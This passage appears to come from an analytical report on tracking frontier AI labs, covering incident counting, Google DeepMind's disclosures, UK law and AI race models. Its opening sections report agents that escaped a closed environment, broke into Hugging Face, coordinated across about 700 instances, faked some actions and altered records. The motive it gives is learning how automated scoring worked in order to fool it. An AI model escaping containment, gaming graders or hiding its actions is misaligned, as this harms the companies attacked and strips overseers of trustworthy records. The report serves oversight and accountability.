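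The incidents also differ in kind. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment. In the Hugging Face case, the models first had to escape a closed environment, and some of them altered records of their actions. Amodei called the incidents elsewhere in the industry, including Anthropic's, similar to that case but less severe. As head of Anthropic, he has an interest in the comparison, but the published details support him on Anthropic's incidents.

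### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face break-in with the security company CrowdStrike, and Hugging Face did its own review. OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine the models' behavior. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings on August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

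METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a much larger event than OpenAI's first statement did. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In roughly 7% of the records METR evaluated, agents had successfully faked some of their actions, though only on a small scale.

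METR also corrected OpenAI's July explanation of why the models broke in. OpenAI had written that the models did it to get the test answers. METR concluded that they did it mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it. The difference affects what a developer should fix, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

The investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records, and they described those agents as often unreliable. Their work mainly covered July 7 to 13 and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no redaction hid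 anything important to its conclusions.

METR depends on good relations with developers and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It also acknowledged that this had influenced decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stood by its findings. OpenAI extended the visit from two days to six and provided more data after METR pointed out gaps.

### Why a longer list of incidents can mean a safer company

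With several companies reporting break-ins, it is tempting to count them and rank the companies. The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on four things:

reported incidents = test runs × incidents per run × share detected × share disclosed

Only the second describes how the models behave. In the invented example below, two companies run the same number of tests. Company A's models behave better than Company B's. Company A also monitors its models closely and reports everything it finds, while Company B does neither.

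| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Incidents per 1,000 runs | 1 | 4 |
| Actual incidents | 10 | 40 |
| Share detected | 90% | 10% |
| Incidents detected | 9 | 4 |
| Share of those disclosed | 100% | 50% |
| **Incidents reported** | **9** | **2** |

Company A appears to have more than four times as many incidents as Company B, but it actually has a quarter as many. A news outlet that ranked companies by the reported numbers would punish A for its honesty and give B a reason to keep ignoring its incidents.

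OpenAI may soon face the same problem. Before the Hugging Face break-in, it did not monitor every training and test run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such runs with its more capable models, which takes roughly 20% of the computing power that those runs use. If the new system works, OpenAI will find incidents it would previously have missed, so its count could rise even while its models' behavior improves. A company that monitored less could spend less and have fewer embarrassing incidents to report.

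### What a fair comparison would need

Companies would first have to count the same things. The Hugging Face case is one incident if we count attacks, five if we count Hugging Face and the four accounts on other services, and about 700 if we count the agents that took part. The news reports on Google counted the companies its models had entered, while Anthropic counted separate episodes. Official bodies don't agree on definitions either. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in an international database, classes the case as an incident because it directly led to harm, but a California official decided it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Under a common definition, companies should also separate break-ins from near misses and record how serious each one was.

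Companies would also have to disclose how much they test and under what conditions. Ten break-ins in a million runs suggest better behavior than ten in a thousand only if the tests are alike. A model told to hack and run without safeguards has far more opportunity to cause trouble than one fixing spreadsheets. Dividing by the number of runs can also mislead when agents communicate and so don't act independently, as with the 700 agents in July, which were closer to one large failure than to 700 separate ones.

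The hardest number to obtain is the share of incidents that a company detects. An evaluator with inside access could estimate it by planting harmless imitations of real incidents and counting how many the company's monitors catch. Suppose Company B's monitors caught 5 of 50, or 10%, and B had detected four real incidents. The best estimate of the true number of incidents would then be 4 / 0.10 = 40. With only 50 planted cases, the detection rate could plausibly be between 3% and 22%, which would put the true number between about 18 and 120. Even this rough estimate would place B behind Company A, reversing the order in the public reports. The estimate would be too low if the imitations were easier to spot than real incidents, which is likely when models try to hide what they do.

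Serious cases also need independent investigation, since counting incidents doesn't show why a model misbehaved. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and examine the worst ones to learn the models' motives and how training produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says outside evaluation also needs measurement standards and a requirement to fix the faults it finds (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Investigators would need similar access at every company, because otherwise the company that gives them access will again have the longest list of known faults.

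## A worked case: following Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has no known equivalent of the outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic, so anyone following it has to rely mostly on public records. It is harder to follow from those records than either rival. Testers can measure its released models as well as theirs, and its safety reports have improved greatly since a dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. But its owner, Alphabet, doesn't report the lab's computing power, costs or staff separately, and little is public about its internal models.

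### One lab, three companies

DeepMind began as an independent company in London, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups, to form Google DeepMind. The lab is a division of Google, and three companies share responsibility for its work.

| Company | Role | Main public record |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Technologies Limited, London | Does research and development for other Alphabet companies | Annual accounts at the UK company register |
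| Google LLC, California | Owns DeepMind Technologies indirectly, supports it financially and releases the Gemini models | Model cards and safety reports |
| Alphabet Inc., California | Owns Google | Filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission |

The lab's leadership changed in August 2026, as Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind cofounder who has proposed a standards body for frontier AI, stepped down as chief executive. He became chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab from California and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

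Engineers interviewed for *Behind the exit of DeepMind’s CEO* (Nolan, 2026) thought that the lab was losing some of its independence and that power was moving from London to California. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said the lab would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. Either way, a Google executive in California now runs Gemini day to day.

California's SB 53 almost certainly covers Google. Alphabet easily passes the law's revenue test, and a frontier model very likely exceeds the law's compute threshold, although Google doesn't publish Gemini's training compute. The EU's AI Act applies because Google offers Gemini in the EU. The UK, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has no comparable law.

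### British accounts and American filings

UK law requires DeepMind Technologies to file audited accounts, but the company sells only to other Alphabet companies. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 reports turnover of £1,325 million, all from research and development for the group. The fee it charges includes a profit margin. Turnover fell by 13% in 2024, but profit rose from £113 million to £174 million because expenses fell faster.

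DeepMind's turnover fell that year, but this is not good evidence that it did less research. The directors attribute the lower expenses to smaller charges from other Alphabet companies, so the change may only reflect how Alphabet divides its costs. The accounts also appear to cover only the British part of the lab, since DeepMind Technologies had no branches abroad and the directors report that the merger with Google Brain had no impact on the company's operations.

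The accounts can't be used to estimate compute. The company's equipment and other physical assets were worth only £176,000, so the chips it uses must belong to other parts of the group. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating in 2024, an average of 0.84 megawatts. That would power fewer than 600 H100 chips by Epoch AI's conversion, while Epoch AI estimates that the whole lab used the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025. The energy figure therefore evidently covers offices and not data centers.

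DeepMind's staff numbers are also hard to work out, because other Alphabet companies employ its workforce and charge it for the payroll. The figures for OpenAI's UK arm are clearer. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports from the company's accounts that it had an average of 110 staff, who cost £258 million. Neither company has to state how many of its people work on safety.

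The directors list competition, changing laws and the loss of talented staff as DeepMind's principal risks. They don't mention harm that a model might cause.

A more recent official record is the company's return on how quickly it pays suppliers. DeepMind Technologies (2026) reported paying invoices worth about £15 million in the first half of 2026. Its expenses in 2024 averaged £557 million per half-year, which suggests that nearly all its costs arise inside Alphabet.

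Alphabet's filings come out sooner, but they combine the lab with the rest of the group. Even the most relevant item, "Alphabet-level activities", doesn't show how much of the spending on shared AI research went to Gemini or to safety.

Google's model cards and framework reports are specific to its models, so they are more useful for judging safety. The UK AI Security Institute can add an independent check, but Google decides whether and when to give it a model. The timing of that access became part of the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

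### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and advertised it as well ahead of rival models on common benchmarks. Within days, according to TIME, the company had made it available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google had not yet published a safety report.

| Date in 2025 | Days since release | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | 0 | Google releases the model as "experimental", with no safety report |
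| April 2 | 8 | Google tells Fortune that it tested the model before release and that a report is coming |
| April 3 | 9 | Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, explains that there is no report because the release is experimental |
| April 16 | 22 | Google publishes a short model card that doesn't mention outside testing |
| April 28 | 34 | Google adds a 17-page document with test results and mentions outside testers without naming them |
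| Late June | About 90 | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| August 29 | 157 | Parliamentarians publish their letter, and Google confirms that the UK institute received the model |

In *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) identified three sets of promises that Google appeared to have broken. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on major new models, including the results of safety tests. That October, it accepted a G7 code of conduct that calls for public reporting on models' capabilities and limitations. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its models' risks.

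The campaign group PauseAI, which wants a halt to frontier AI development, focused on the Seoul promise. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* says Google explicitly violated it by refusing to tell reporters whether the UK institute had tested the model. PauseAI UK then organized an open letter to Hassabis. News reports counted 60 signatories, but its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. Fourteen sit in the House of Commons, 22 in the House of Lords and 27 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

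The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to disclose who tests each model and when.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK institute. It told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had also examined the model. But Google gave the UK institute the model only after releasing it, so the institute's findings could not have affected the decision to release it.

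Google may well have kept its promise to assess risks before release, since nothing public contradicts its statement that it did. The Seoul commitments ask companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so giving the UK institute the model late wasn't clearly a breach either. Google's failure to explain the role of outsiders is harder to excuse. It gave a basic answer only after five months and repeated questions from journalists, although the commitments set no deadline. Even then, it gave the testers' names to a news magazine, and Wan and colleagues' transparency index still listed the names as undisclosed that December.

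Google's argument that the release was experimental is weak. It might justify a delay for a small trial, but not for a model that hundreds of millions of people could use.

Other companies behaved similarly. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, the same delay as for Google's first model card. At the time of the letter, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that his group had focused on Google because it was nearby. The amount of criticism a company attracts is therefore a poor guide to how its record compares with others'.

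News reports can also get the details of a promise wrong. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) and TIME both dated the Seoul summit to February 2024, three months too early. A tracker should work from the original text of the commitments.

### Reporting on Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google's reporting has since become faster and more complete. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it named the UK institute among the bodies that had early access, and Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the outside assessors. It published a model card and a report on dangerous capabilities the same month.

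*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to safety and was published on October 13, the day of the model's public release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, is more than 90 pages long and has separate passages on outside testing for weapons of mass destruction, hacking and harmful manipulation. It also covers whether the model recognized when it was being tested on weapons and deliberately underperformed.

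The report also covers the use of AI in research, which is usually hard to learn about from outside the company. Google assessed this itself and found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, with people still involved, but was not significantly accelerating the whole process. This doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's finding of much faster progress at Anthropic, because research at the two companies may differ and progress can speed up for reasons other than AI.

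The report was less timely for the cybersecurity partners who received Argon early. Gemini 4 Carbon followed soon afterward, and Kavukcuoglu presented it as particularly strong in cybersecurity and long tasks. Tests of Argon can't establish that a stronger model is safe, so a tracker has to look for tests of Carbon itself.

SB 53's reporting duties may explain part of the improvement, but Google published its Gemini 3 documents before the law took effect. The EU's code of practice and the public criticism may also have helped, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

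A delayed release is not necessarily a sign of caution, either. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines in 2026, and three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the cause was a failure to prioritize coding ability.

### What UK law requires

The UK has no statute that places special duties on frontier developers, although general laws such as data protection law apply to them. During the 2024 election campaign Peter Kyle, later technology secretary, promised to require leading companies to share their safety tests. TIME reports that the government delayed its plans for regulation while trying to align itself with the Trump administration. The King's Speech of May 13, 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, announced 37 bills but no further regulation of AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

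The government became more active in the autumn. On October 12 it announced measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and the AI minister gave a speech the same day (Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The plans include changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents (Muncaster (2026), *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The announcement did not itself change the law, and five weeks later members of Parliament found large gaps.

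The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, lists ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models, of mandatory incident reporting, of a power to stop dangerous activity, and of protection for whistleblowers. The committee has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, but it can only recommend changes.

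The AI Security Institute's access to models therefore depends on agreement with the companies. It can't compel a developer to hand over a model or to delay a release until the institute has finished testing. It can publish findings and advise ministers. On November 30, for example, the government published a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had written to the prime minister, Andy Burnham.

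The institute depends on the companies' goodwill, which puts it in an awkward position. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. The government also has an agreement with DeepMind to use AI in science and clean energy (Kahn, 2025, *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*). The agreement gives officials a reason to avoid a public quarrel with the company, although there is no public evidence that it has affected any test.

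### How the three leading developers compare

Google DeepMind is harder to track than Anthropic and OpenAI. The difference is smallest for released models, which anyone can test, and greatest for internal ones. Alphabet is a listed company, but its accounts don't show how Google divides its chips, so they don't make the lab's compute easier to estimate. The top of Epoch AI's range for that compute is 2.5 times the bottom, compared with 2.0 times for Anthropic and 1.7 times for OpenAI. Google DeepMind's secrecy may also have contributed to its lower grade in the AI Safety Index. Safety staffing is hard to track at all three labs.

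| Topic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of released models | Good: independent test scores, though the several Gemini 4 models are easy to confuse | Good: independent test scores | Good: independent test scores |
| Compute | Weak: depends on guesses about the lab's share of Google's chips | Good: the company has disclosed its electrical power | Fair: a leaked memo, and spending figures in an investor filing |
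| Internal models | Weak: a month-long METR study in early 2026, and Google's own assessment of research automation | Fair: four outside assessors, each with a fixed scope | Good: a risk report on internal models, and six METR staff with continuing access |
| Safety staffing | Weak: other Alphabet companies employ the staff | Weak: job advertisements, and UK accounts that cover one office's payroll | Weak: job advertisements, and an estimate of safety's share of research compute in one week |
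| Incidents | Fair: Google confirmed that its models broke into three companies' systems | Good: outside investigators examined the Hugging Face break-in on site | Fair: the company published its own assessment of four incidents |

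## Whether the comparisons show a race, and whether tracking makes it worse

People often sum up comparisons of the frontier developers by saying that the companies are in a race. The word combines three claims: that the developers are close in capability, that being close makes them less careful, and that this carelessness is dangerous. There is good evidence that they are close, but less that competition has made them careless. The danger depends largely on models that nobody has built yet. Some theorists worry that tracking could make a race worse, because companies that know how close their rivals are may take more risks.

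### How close the developers are

In August 2026, the best public models of all five developers were within a little over six months of each other at the usual pace of progress. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a similar estimate in November, writing that frontier companies in the US are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei can draw on more than public scores because he knows what Anthropic has in-house, but he can't see what his rivals have in-house.

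Close scores don't show that anyone is racing. The companies buy similar chips, hire from the same pool of people and read the same papers, so they might stay level without trying to beat each other. A race also requires a reward for finishing first, and economists who model AI races assume there is one.

### A simple model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a model that later researchers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down:

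score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins, and only the winner's AI matters. It works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

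Each team picks the safety level that suits it best given what the others do, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The choice depends on what the teams know.

Suppose first that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. But the team also runs an extra risk ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

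s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (en)

If all capabilities are public, the leader only has to worry about the runner-up. Call the gap between them Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must cut its own safety level to just under s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up has no reason to overtake when these are equal, which gives

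s = Δ / e

A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level s = x / (en − e + 1), so more capable teams choose higher safety levels. In all three cases the safety level can't exceed 1.

In one example, two bitter rivals (e = 1) have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, with μ = 2. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 2 / (1 × 2) = 1, and there is no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own capability, they choose safety levels of 0.75 and 0.6. The stronger team still wins, by 0.75 to 0.6 (capability minus safety), with a 25% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the gap is 0.3, so the leader's safety level drops to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

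If the weaker team's capability is only 0.3, the gap is 1.2, and a leader that knows this can take full precautions and stay ahead. With private information, it would still choose 0.75 because it can't tell that its rival is far behind. Public information therefore reduces the risk when rivals are far apart but increases it when they are close.

To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues averaged over all the capabilities that the teams could have:

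| What each team knows | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ ≥ en |
| Its own capability | 1 − nμ/((n+1)(en−e+1)) if μ < en−e+1; otherwise (en−e+1)ⁿ/((n+1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − μ/(e(n+1)) if μ < e; otherwise add (μ−e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n+1)μⁿ) |

The formulas give these results in three cases:

| Case | Knows nothing | Knows its own capability | Knows everyone's |
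|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues call the pattern in the top row the curse of too much information. It doesn't hold in the middle row, where the teams are less hostile and skill counts for less. There, making capabilities public is safer than leaving each team to know only its own. With five teams, which is the number of frontier developers, information hardly matters because having so many rivals already makes everyone careless.

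In the model, teams choose once and compete for a single prize, whereas real developers release several AI models a year and the runner-up keeps its customers. The model also assumes that a losing team's AI can do no harm.

### When information lowers the danger

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the assumption that the higher score always wins. In their model of two competing states, luck plays a part:

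chance that state 1 wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), k is each state's capability minus its safety level, and m is the race's decisiveness. At m = 0 the winner is random. At m = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time, and as m grows, even a tiny lead comes close to guaranteeing victory. Public information was riskier than private information only when m was high. In one example, it became riskier at m = 6. When m is lower, luck matters more, so a leader who sees a close rival gains less by cutting corners, and both states stay more careful.

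The researchers illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile program and kept the truth secret. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the US built missiles quickly. By 1961 the US had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented that buildup. Information had the opposite effect in 1957, when the launch of the satellite Sputnik showed the US that its rival was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower then gave priority to the delayed US satellite program. These examples make the mechanism easier to believe, but they don't test the theory because the researchers chose them to fit it.

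Being ahead in AI doesn't look very decisive so far. First place has changed several times since 2025, and the companies that lost it stayed in business. That could change if a company with a small lead used its models to speed up its own research and pulled away. Outsiders would most want to know who is ahead at that point, but the information would also be more dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race is more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. This assumption fits the AI industry better, since a model could escape from the fifth-placed company as well as from the leader.

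Companies can also respond to each other over time, which neither of these models allows. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that continually adjust how fast they develop AI. Safety knowledge grows at its own steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The result depends on how the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, compares with two cutoffs:

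lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)
upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

The letter g stands for the speed of safety progress as a share of the fastest possible AI development. A firm's profits rise with its own progress at rate α and fall with its rival's progress at rate β. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs for the level of danger are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain restraint because the danger is too small to deter either of them. Above 1, restraint is stable and an all-out race isn't. Between the cutoffs, both are stable, so two firms might race only because each expects the other to, even though both would prefer to go slowly.

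Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its progress for L months, it can build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival notices. With a four-month delay and g = 0.5, the lead equals two months of work at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that showing internal progress to outsiders, such as METR's embedded evaluators, makes restraint possible in more situations. It doesn't guarantee restraint, since both firms might still race.

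The models differ on the effect of information mainly because they assume rivals use it differently. In a single contest, a company that learns a rival is close has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. Over a longer period, companies can use the same information to check that their rivals haven't sped up.

Public rankings probably add little to a race, because developers can test each other's released models themselves. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week after Claude Fable 5.2 took first place, but building a frontier model takes months, so the ranking could at most have affected the release date. Rivals can learn something new from reports on unreleased models, which could either alarm or reassure them. An evaluator can limit the harm by confirming that a company is keeping to a promised pace, without publishing its exact lead or its methods.

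### Has competition made the companies less careful?

A laboratory experiment gives some support to the idea that competition encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but it carried a growing risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%.

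The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but neither prediction held. Looking for other patterns among the 338 participants, they found that players took more risks after a rival had done so. For players who were level and had just played safe, a rival's unsafe choice raised the odds of an unsafe choice by a factor of about 1.8. Players who were behind also took more risks than those ahead, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. Volunteers playing for small sums may also behave differently from executives with a safety staff, lawyers and investors.

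The three developers with the best public models in August 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) ranked in the same order in July's AI Safety Index, and Meta and SpaceXAI took the last two places in both rankings. Companies may neglect safety when they fall behind, but successful companies also have more money for safety work, and a company's culture could affect both its models and its safety grades. Five companies are too few to separate these explanations. A better test would be to follow one company over time and check whether it gives testers fewer days with a new model when a rival is close behind.

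The strongest evidence that competition affects safety decisions is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all made some of their written safety promises depend on their competitors' behavior. Investors may add to the pressure. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings about AI, though another investor found the warnings credible.

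But the companies have also slowed down while their rivals were close. In August, when OpenAI and Anthropic were too close to rank, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Its models had earlier broken into Hugging Face, so embarrassment and a state investigation may also have influenced the decision. Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). The delay probably lost the company sales, but it may not have slowed research, because staff could still use the model.

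### How much danger a race adds

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the danger. His model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. Each has an incentive to go faster than is good for the group, because speed improves its chance of winning a commercial prize and because it considers only its own share of the losses if a catastrophe destroys all three.

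In the main scenario, competing companies get through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that suited all three companies would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%, mostly because safety research would have more time.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, but they are not themselves a forecast. Gan also adjusted the strength of the competition until his companies spent half of their compute on research. He therefore assumed fast racing and used the model to work out what could explain it, so the model can't show that real companies are racing.

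Gan's finding about unilateral restraint depends less on the exact figures. In the model, if one company slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and much of the danger remains. Sharing research would work better than one company's promise to slow down, because if all the companies published every discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the common pace. Gan notes that real open-source releases come late, leave out some research, and also help foreign rivals.

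There is little direct evidence of how much danger competition adds now. AI agents did real damage when they broke into outside systems in 2026, but nothing close to a catastrophe followed. In July, METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models to be low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. The case that racing is dangerous therefore rests mostly on what more capable models might do and on whether safety researchers would make good use of extra time.

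### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" given how close his US rivals are.

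Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported a much smaller effect. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. The AI Futures Project measures progress in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. The group estimates how much effective compute it would take to build an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). During the six weeks, Anthropic's staff can still run experiments, improve their methods and use existing models to help. The January run will benefit from that work, so it can make up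 most of the lost time.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the same weakness in a different plan. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Companies would promise not to go below a certain perplexity for a time. If they kept discovering better training methods during that period, they could catch up very quickly once the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues still support the plan because even a temporary slowdown provides more time.

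A simplified calculation, which is not the AI Futures Project's own, shows how a six-week delay can set research back by only a few days. Suppose the next model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster than the current one does. Getting it 42 days late would set the company back by 42 × 0.06 = 2.5 days of research.

The delay would matter more if the next model turned out to be dangerous, because training it six weeks later would postpone the danger by up to six weeks. The forecasts behind the estimate are also unstable. In August, the most bullish of the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2029. By November 10, the group expected this in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

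Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they measure different things. A company that releases a model six weeks late may lose customers to a rival even if its research hardly slows. So the delay is better evidence that Anthropic will accept a commercial cost than that Anthropic has slowed AI development. The delay could also be useful without slowing development, if Anthropic uses the time to protect its model weights from theft.

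Outsiders can't easily check how much the delay set Anthropic back. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models, and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. METR's embedded staff could settle the question by looking at the training schedule.

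Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland projects that continuing this throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The wait has more effect than the training delay because it applies to every new model and slows how quickly each model can help build the next. The effect is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

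### The "race to the top"

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition doesn't have to make companies careless, because a careful company can use market pressure to raise standards at others. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic would show that a responsible practice is possible, and competitors would copy it to attract staff and customers. He doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

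His main example is recruitment. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy has a drawback. A leading company has the most influence over others, but by staying ahead it also speeds up the whole field.

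In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is running two races and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", so getting everyone to match them isn't worth the extra speed. Amodei concedes that a company can also raise standards from second place, and Mowshowitz uses this concession against the claim that Anthropic needs to lead. He likes the recruitment effect but suspects some candidates praise a practice only because they want the job, which could mislead other companies about its importance.

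At least eleven other companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. Competition for staff may have been one reason, but METR and the Seoul summit had also encouraged companies to publish them.

OpenAI and Anthropic promised embedded evaluators on the same day, which is more suggestive of a race. But OpenAI's version turned out to be narrower, and OpenAI already had its own reasons to give outsiders access after the Hugging Face break-in.

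Weaker standards can spread in the same way. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their safety promises one after another within about a year. Anthropic doesn't always go first, either. OpenAI paused some of its training three months before Anthropic announced its delay. These sequences show that the companies watch each other, but they don't show that the good done by Anthropic's example outweighs the harm done by its speed. Amodei's account of recruitment would be more convincing if he named the practices and the companies that adopted them.

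### Would China catch up?

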